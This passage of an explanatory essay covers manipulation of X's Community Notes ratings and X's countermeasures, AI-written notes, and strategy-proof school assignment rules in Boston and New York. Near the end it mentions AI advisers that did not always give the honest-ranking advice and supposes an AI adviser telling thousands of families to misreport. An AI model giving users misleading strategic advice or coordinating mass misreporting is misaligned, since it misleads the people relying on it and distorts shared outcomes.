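Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes one such campaign, in which a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note had reached Helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it, and lost that status after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the loss, because other contributors could also rate the note. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

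### X's countermeasures

X has added several safeguards to the core formula. It looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns and can discard their ratings. It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and notes that do badly in this check need more ratings. A note also needs at least four Helpful ratings from each side of the axis. Once X is showing a note, the score sometimes has to fall slightly below 0.40 before X removes it.

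Selvam and colleagues helped X introduce a further check, which recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X asked contributors to give. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, X doesn't show the note. Manipulators can otherwise rate whichever notes they like, but they have no control over when X will ask them for a rating. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, a group would need about a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the sample.

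Most of these safeguards can only hold a note back, so they make it harder to force a bad note through but do little to help a good note that a small group is blocking.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes a change that might help with both problems. The current formula gives all raters equal influence on a note's score after accounting for their viewpoints. The proposed version gives more influence to raters whose past ratings track the estimated quality of notes. In tests on 45 million real ratings, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy on widely seen notes, and simulated attacks moved its scores much less. But it would strengthen the existing incentive to rate with the expected consensus, and a patient manipulator could build up a good record before using it to sway scores.

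### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to propose notes, while human contributors still do all the rating. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the daily number of notes reaching Helpful status had risen by 86% a year later. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed, but its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings. Of the posts with a Helpful note, 42% had proposals only from AI and 30% only from people.

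This gives X more influence over the outcome, even though it casts no votes. DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs all six AI writers that dominate the system. Contributors can reject any note, but they can only choose among notes that someone has proposed. X trains its writer on past ratings to produce notes that contributors are likely to approve, and the writer skips posts where it predicts its notes would fail. Skipping them saves raters' time but could direct effort away from the claims the camps disagree about most.

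The AI writer may also make blocking easier. It withdraws its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings. A few hostile contributors who rate quickly might therefore get a note withdrawn before most others have seen it. The writer's prediction accounts for which side the ratings come from, which could limit the problem, but Miller and colleagues report no test with strategic raters.

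### Giving up decisiveness

Unlike a decisive rule, which always reaches a verdict, Community Notes leaves most notes undecided. In the data up to January 2025, 7.9% of notes had Helpful status, 4.0% were Not Helpful, and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Disagreement is only part of the reason. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, and in practice a note needs at least ten to appear.

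Notes that succeed often arrive late. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours, by which time most people who will see a post have already seen it. X began testing a new scoring method in November 2025 after criticism that notes were slow, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). In July 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, announced a different remedy, in which X would message users about posts that receive a note (Campbell, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*, 2026).

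Wojcik and colleagues, who designed the system, write that they valued precision over recall, meaning they would rather miss good notes than show bad ones, because bad notes could harm the community and the company's reputation. The argument for this choice is that a post without a note is no worse than it was before, while a false or partisan note would carry the system's authority. Agreement across camps also seems to make notes more persuasive. In the designers' survey experiment, people who saw a selected note were about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading post. In a separate test on Twitter, people who could see a post's note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the post.

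However, showing no note favours whoever posted the misleading claim. Each camp can block a note by withholding its agreement, so the camp that spreads more false claims gains more from this veto. Agreement is also least likely on the most divisive claims. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) makes this a central criticism. The safe-default argument is weakest just before an election, when a correction that arrives a day late may be useless.

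How much harm a missing note does also depends on what else a platform does about false claims. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has adopted a similar algorithm, and TikTok and YouTube have introduced systems inspired by X's. Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States when it introduced notes, so a post the camps can't agree on no longer has professional fact-checking as a second route to correction. According to Meta's early figures, it published only about 6% of proposed notes. The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide US vote under the new system. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that the notes challenged politicians' posts, though some commented in other ways instead of checking facts.

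## School assignment in Boston and New York

A city has to find every child a school before term starts, whereas Community Notes can leave a note undecided. Many American districts ask families to rank schools and use an algorithm to assign the places. These algorithms aren't AI, but they also mediate between people. Boston and New York both moved to rules designed to make it safe for families to rank schools honestly, and researchers had the data to measure what students lost in exchange for strategy-proofness.

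### Boston's old rule

*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes the procedure Boston used until 2005, now known as the Boston mechanism. Each school gave priority to students who had a sibling there or lived within walking distance, and a lottery broke ties. In the first round, each school filled its places only from the students who had listed it first, and those places were final. The remaining students then competed for any places left at their second choices, and so on.

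Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla apply to Hill, Park and Lake, three schools with one place each. Ana's true ranking is Hill > Park > Lake, and Ben and Carla's is Park > Hill > Lake. Each school ranks applicants by lottery order, which is Ana, Carla, Ben, except that Ben comes first at Hill because his sister is a student there.

If everyone ranks the schools honestly, Ana gets Hill and Carla gets Park ahead of Ben. Hill is full by the second round, so Ben ends up at Lake, his last choice. He had the best claim to Hill and would have got it by listing it first.

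### Deferred acceptance

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described the alternative, deferred acceptance, in 1962. Schools hold places only provisionally until the end, so a student with higher priority can still displace someone who applied earlier. With the same honest rankings, it works as follows:

1. Ana applies to Hill, and Ben and Carla apply to Park. Hill holds its place for Ana. Park holds its place for Carla and rejects Ben.
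2. Ben applies to Hill, which takes him and rejects Ana.
3. Ana applies to Park, which takes her and rejects Carla.
4. Carla applies to Hill, which keeps Ben and rejects her.
5. Carla applies to Lake, which has a free place. All three students now have a school, so the places become final.

When the other two students are honest, Ben's menu under both rules is Hill and Lake, but never Park. If he honestly lists Park first, he gets Lake under the Boston mechanism and Hill, which he prefers, under deferred acceptance. Deferred acceptance always gives honest students the best school on their menu, so it is strategy-proof for them. It is also stable, meaning that no student would rather attend a school that has a free place or has taken someone with lower priority.

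Deferred acceptance can be strategy-proof for students despite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the theorem assumes that people may rank whole outcomes in any order. An outcome here is a complete list of which student goes to which school, and deferred acceptance only has to handle students who care only about their own place. This restricts the domain of preferences, as single-peakedness does for the median rule.

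The restriction matters in practice. Carla ends up at Lake whatever she reports, but her failed application to Park sets off the rejections that keep Ana and Ben from their first choices. If she listed Lake first, Ana would get Hill and Ben would get Park, so Carla would have a reason to misreport if she wanted her friend Ana to be happy.

The guarantee also covers only students. Some New York schools rank applicants by their own preferences, and no stable rule can be strategy-proof for both students and schools.

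### Why Boston changed its rule

Boston's school guide advised families to consider "less popular schools" for a better chance of getting their first choice. The West Zone Parents Group told members who put a popular school first to put a safer one second. A school with more first-choice applicants than places fills up in the first round, so listing it second wastes that choice.

Many families evidently knew this. The Lyndon, a sought-after elementary school with 50 places, had 151 students who listed it first and only 45 who listed it second. But other families did not know it. Of the 15,135 students whose applications Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues analysed, 2,910 (19%) listed oversubscribed schools as both their first and second choices. Of these, 782 got none of the schools on their list, including 63 who would have got one if they had deleted their second choice.

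Under the old system, 77% to 86% of students in the main entry grades got the school they had listed first. Families had often listed that school first because they thought they could get in, so the high percentages were weak evidence that they were getting what they wanted.

Superintendent Thomas Payzant told the Boston School Committee that a strategy-proof algorithm would level the playing field for parents who did not strategise well. In July 2005, the committee voted to adopt deferred acceptance.

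Boston had another strategy-proof option, top trading cycles, which lets students trade their priorities. Ana wants Hill, where Ben has the highest priority, and Ben wants Park, where Ana does. They trade, both get their first choices, and Carla gets Lake. This rule is always efficient for students, and a community taskforce had initially recommended it, but Payzant was uneasy about letting families trade away priorities such as the one for siblings. Boston therefore gave up efficiency to protect priorities, although strategy-proofness alone did not require this.

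### Who gains from a manipulable rule

Pathak and Sönmez (2008) examined the fairness argument in *Leveling the Playing Field*. They modeled the Boston mechanism with some families who always rank schools honestly and others who choose their best response. In equilibrium, honest students lose their priority to strategic students at every school they don't list first. In the equilibrium that is best for strategic families, every strategic family does at least as well as it would under deferred acceptance.

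Families who already strategise never gain when another family learns to do so, and they may lose. This might explain why the leader of the West Zone Parents Group opposed the change at a public hearing, saying, "Don't change the algorithm, but give us more resources".

Honest families don't always lose under the Boston mechanism. If all three students in the example are honest, Carla gets Park, her favourite, whereas deferred acceptance sends her to Lake. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) study large random markets in which lotteries settle many ties. They find that many honest students prefer the Boston mechanism and many strategic students prefer deferred acceptance. A strategy-proof rule still spares families from having to find out which schools are oversubscribed, but it doesn't guarantee every honest family a better school.

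### What New York paid for honesty

New York City began using deferred acceptance in 2003–04 to assign more than 90,000 students a year to high schools. In *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (2009), Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, who helped design the system, measured how much better students' assignments could have been.

The example contains the kind of loss they were looking for. Deferred acceptance assigns Ana to Park and Ben to Hill, although each would prefer the other's place. If they swapped, Carla would stay at Lake. Carla came ahead of Ben at Park only because of the lottery, so the swap would not violate any priority that the school cares about.

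Using about 78,700 students' rankings from 2006–07, the team simulated 250 lotteries. On average, about 1,500 students (1.9%) could have had a school they preferred without making anyone worse off or violating a school's real priorities. Ignoring those priorities would have allowed about 4,300 more (5.5%) to do better, but nearly 35,000 students would then have preferred a school that had admitted someone with lower priority or someone the school ranked below them.

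In Boston's elementary schools, the same two steps would have helped only about seven of roughly 2,900 students. The team suggests that the difference comes mainly from the cities' geography and transport, and from the younger age of Boston's applicants. How much students lose under a strategy-proof system therefore depends heavily on their preferences.

New York could not simply have made the swaps afterwards, because students could then have gained by misreporting their preferences. Suppose Ana's true ranking were Hill > Lake > Park. If she reported it, deferred acceptance would assign Ana to Lake, Ben to Hill and Carla to Park, and no swap could help anyone without hurting someone else. But if Ana knew that the city would make beneficial swaps, she could claim to prefer Park to Lake. She would get Park provisionally and trade it for Hill.

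Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof rule can give every student at least as good a school as deferred acceptance does in every case, and give some student a better one in at least one case. They begin the proof by assuming that such a rule exists. In some case it would then place a student, say Dana, at a school, say Elm, that she prefers to the one deferred acceptance would give her.

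1. Let Dana list Elm as the only school she would accept. Deferred acceptance still can't give her Elm, or this list would have been a profitable lie. It therefore leaves her without a place.
2. The supposed rule must leave her without a place too. It can't drop anyone whom deferred acceptance places, because they would be worse off. It can't place anyone extra either, because deferred acceptance never leaves a place empty while someone who could have it wants it.
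3. Now take a student in Dana's position who really would accept only Elm. Honesty gets her nothing under the supposed rule, but Dana's original list gets her Elm. The rule is therefore manipulable.

The estimate of 1,500 students assumes that families would submit the same honest rankings under a rule that rewarded lying. When everyone can find out which schools are popular, many families probably would not, so the real gain could be smaller. The team writes that it is much less sure how to measure what is lost without a strategy-proof rule.

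The choice of lottery also made a large difference. City officials thought it fairer to draw a new number for each student at every school, but chose one number per student after seeing simulations. Both lotteries are strategy-proof, but in the 2006–07 data, a single number gave about 2,250 more students their first choice and left nearly 190 more without a place.

### Misreporting when it cannot help

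Under a strategy-proof rule, people cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, but they may not realise this. In *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer studied admissions to Israeli graduate programmes in psychology, which began using a version of deferred acceptance in 2014. Some programmes offered both funded and unfunded places, and applicants ranked the two separately. Applicants often reported preferring a place without funding, although the funding came with no conditions. Weaker applicants were more likely to misreport.

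Georgy Artemov, Yeon-Koo Che and Yinghua He found similar mistakes in Australian university admissions, but most did not affect where the applicant ended up. An applicant loses nothing by leaving out a course they had no chance of getting. Such mistakes still mislead officials who use the rankings to judge which courses or schools people want.

Explaining the algorithm may not be enough. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, by Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which people could learn to work out the results of deferred acceptance without understanding that honesty was their best strategy. A description based on menus conveyed that honesty was best more effectively than the other descriptions tested. It changed behaviour only slightly on average, but participants who understood strategyproofness well enough were honest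 at very high rates.

Another response is to choose rules whose incentives are easier to see. The economist Shengwu Li calls a rule obviously strategy-proof if, whenever a person could depart from honesty, the best result they could get by doing so is no better than the worst they could get by staying honest. Letting students choose in turn from the remaining places meets this definition, because each student can take their favourite when their turn comes. Li tested such a rule in the laboratory, with groups choosing prizes. When people submitted rankings in advance, roughly a third of the games ended differently from how they would have if everyone had been honest. When people chose in turn, fewer than a tenth did.

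Deferred acceptance fails Li's test because Carla might get Hill by falsely listing it first, while an honest list might leave her at Lake. To see that honesty is safe, she has to work out that whenever the false list would get her Hill, the honest one would get her Hill or something better. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that, in general, no stable rule is obviously strategy-proof, so a city that wants to respect priorities usually has to rely on families trusting its advice.

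An AI adviser could help here, because the right advice under a strategy-proof rule is simply to rank schools in order of preference. But the agents that Hoshino and colleagues tested did not always follow that advice.

### Strategy-proofness in the large

*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) proposes a weaker standard for rules with many participants. It assumes that the others' reports are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every possible report some chance. A rule meets the standard if, for any such distribution and any small amount ε, there is a group size beyond which nobody can expect to gain more than ε by lying. Honesty therefore only has to be nearly best on average over what the others might report, whereas approximate strategy-proofness, as defined for labelers, requires it to be nearly best against every possible set of reports.

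The Boston mechanism fails even this standard. Suppose 300 students compete for 100 places at each of three schools, with priority set only by lottery. Two hundred students, including Ana, list Park first, and the other 100 list Hill first. Ana values Park at 10, Hill at 9 and Lake at 0. If she lists the schools honestly, she has an even chance of getting Park and otherwise gets Lake, for an average of 5. If she lists Hill first, she is almost certain to get in, for an average of 8.9. Lying would help her just as much with 300,000 students and a thousand times as many places, because her chances depend on where she lists each school.

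Uniform-price auctions pass because all winners pay the same price per unit, and one bidder among thousands barely affects that price. Auctions in which winners pay their own bids fail. Deferred acceptance passes for students because it is strategy-proof for them. For schools, Kojima and Pathak prove in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets* that, under certain conditions, the share of participants who could gain by misreporting approaches zero as the market grows.

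How large a group has to be depends on the rule. One rule that passes is probabilistic serial. Students all build up shares at the same speed, each in a place at their favourite available school, until each student's shares add up to one. A student's share in each school is their chance of getting a place there.

Suppose two students rank Park > Hill > Lake, a third ranks Hill > Lake > Park, and each school has one place. If one of the first two has Ana's values, she gets an average value of 6.5 from ranking the schools honestly and 7 from listing Hill first. With two places at each school and twice as many students of each kind, she still gets 6.5 from an honest ranking, but only 6 from listing Hill first. Fuhito Kojima and Mihai Manea worked out a larger case, in which a student would accept ten schools and the gap in value between each school and the next is the same. An honest ranking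 is exactly optimal for that student once every school has at least 18 places.

Votes on a shared outcome need larger groups. Suppose the option with the most votes wins, with ties decided by a coin toss. Suppose also that your favourite has no chance, and everyone else is equally likely to vote for either of the two leading options. The table shows how much you could raise the chance of the leading option you prefer by voting for it instead of your favourite.

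| People voting | Increase in its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19 percentage points |
| 101 | 4 points |
| 1,001 | 1.3 points |
| 10,001 | 0.4 points |

The gain falls below one point at about 1,600 people, and it would shrink faster if one of the leading options were clearly ahead. Because the gain shrinks as the group grows, almost any ordinary voting rule passes the large-group standard. Passing it is therefore a weaker reason to choose a voting rule than to choose a method of assigning school places.

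The standard also covers only one person lying at a time. If thousands of families used the same AI adviser and it told them all to misreport, their combined effect could be large even though each family's effect alone was tiny.

How much a person can gain from lying depends on the number of people whose reports affect a single outcome, which can be far smaller than the number who use the system. A Community Note can depend on about ten ratings, a Habermas Machine statement on five people and a settlement on two. If a mediator settled a million two-person disputes separately, each person would have as much to gain from lying as if the mediator had settled only their dispute.
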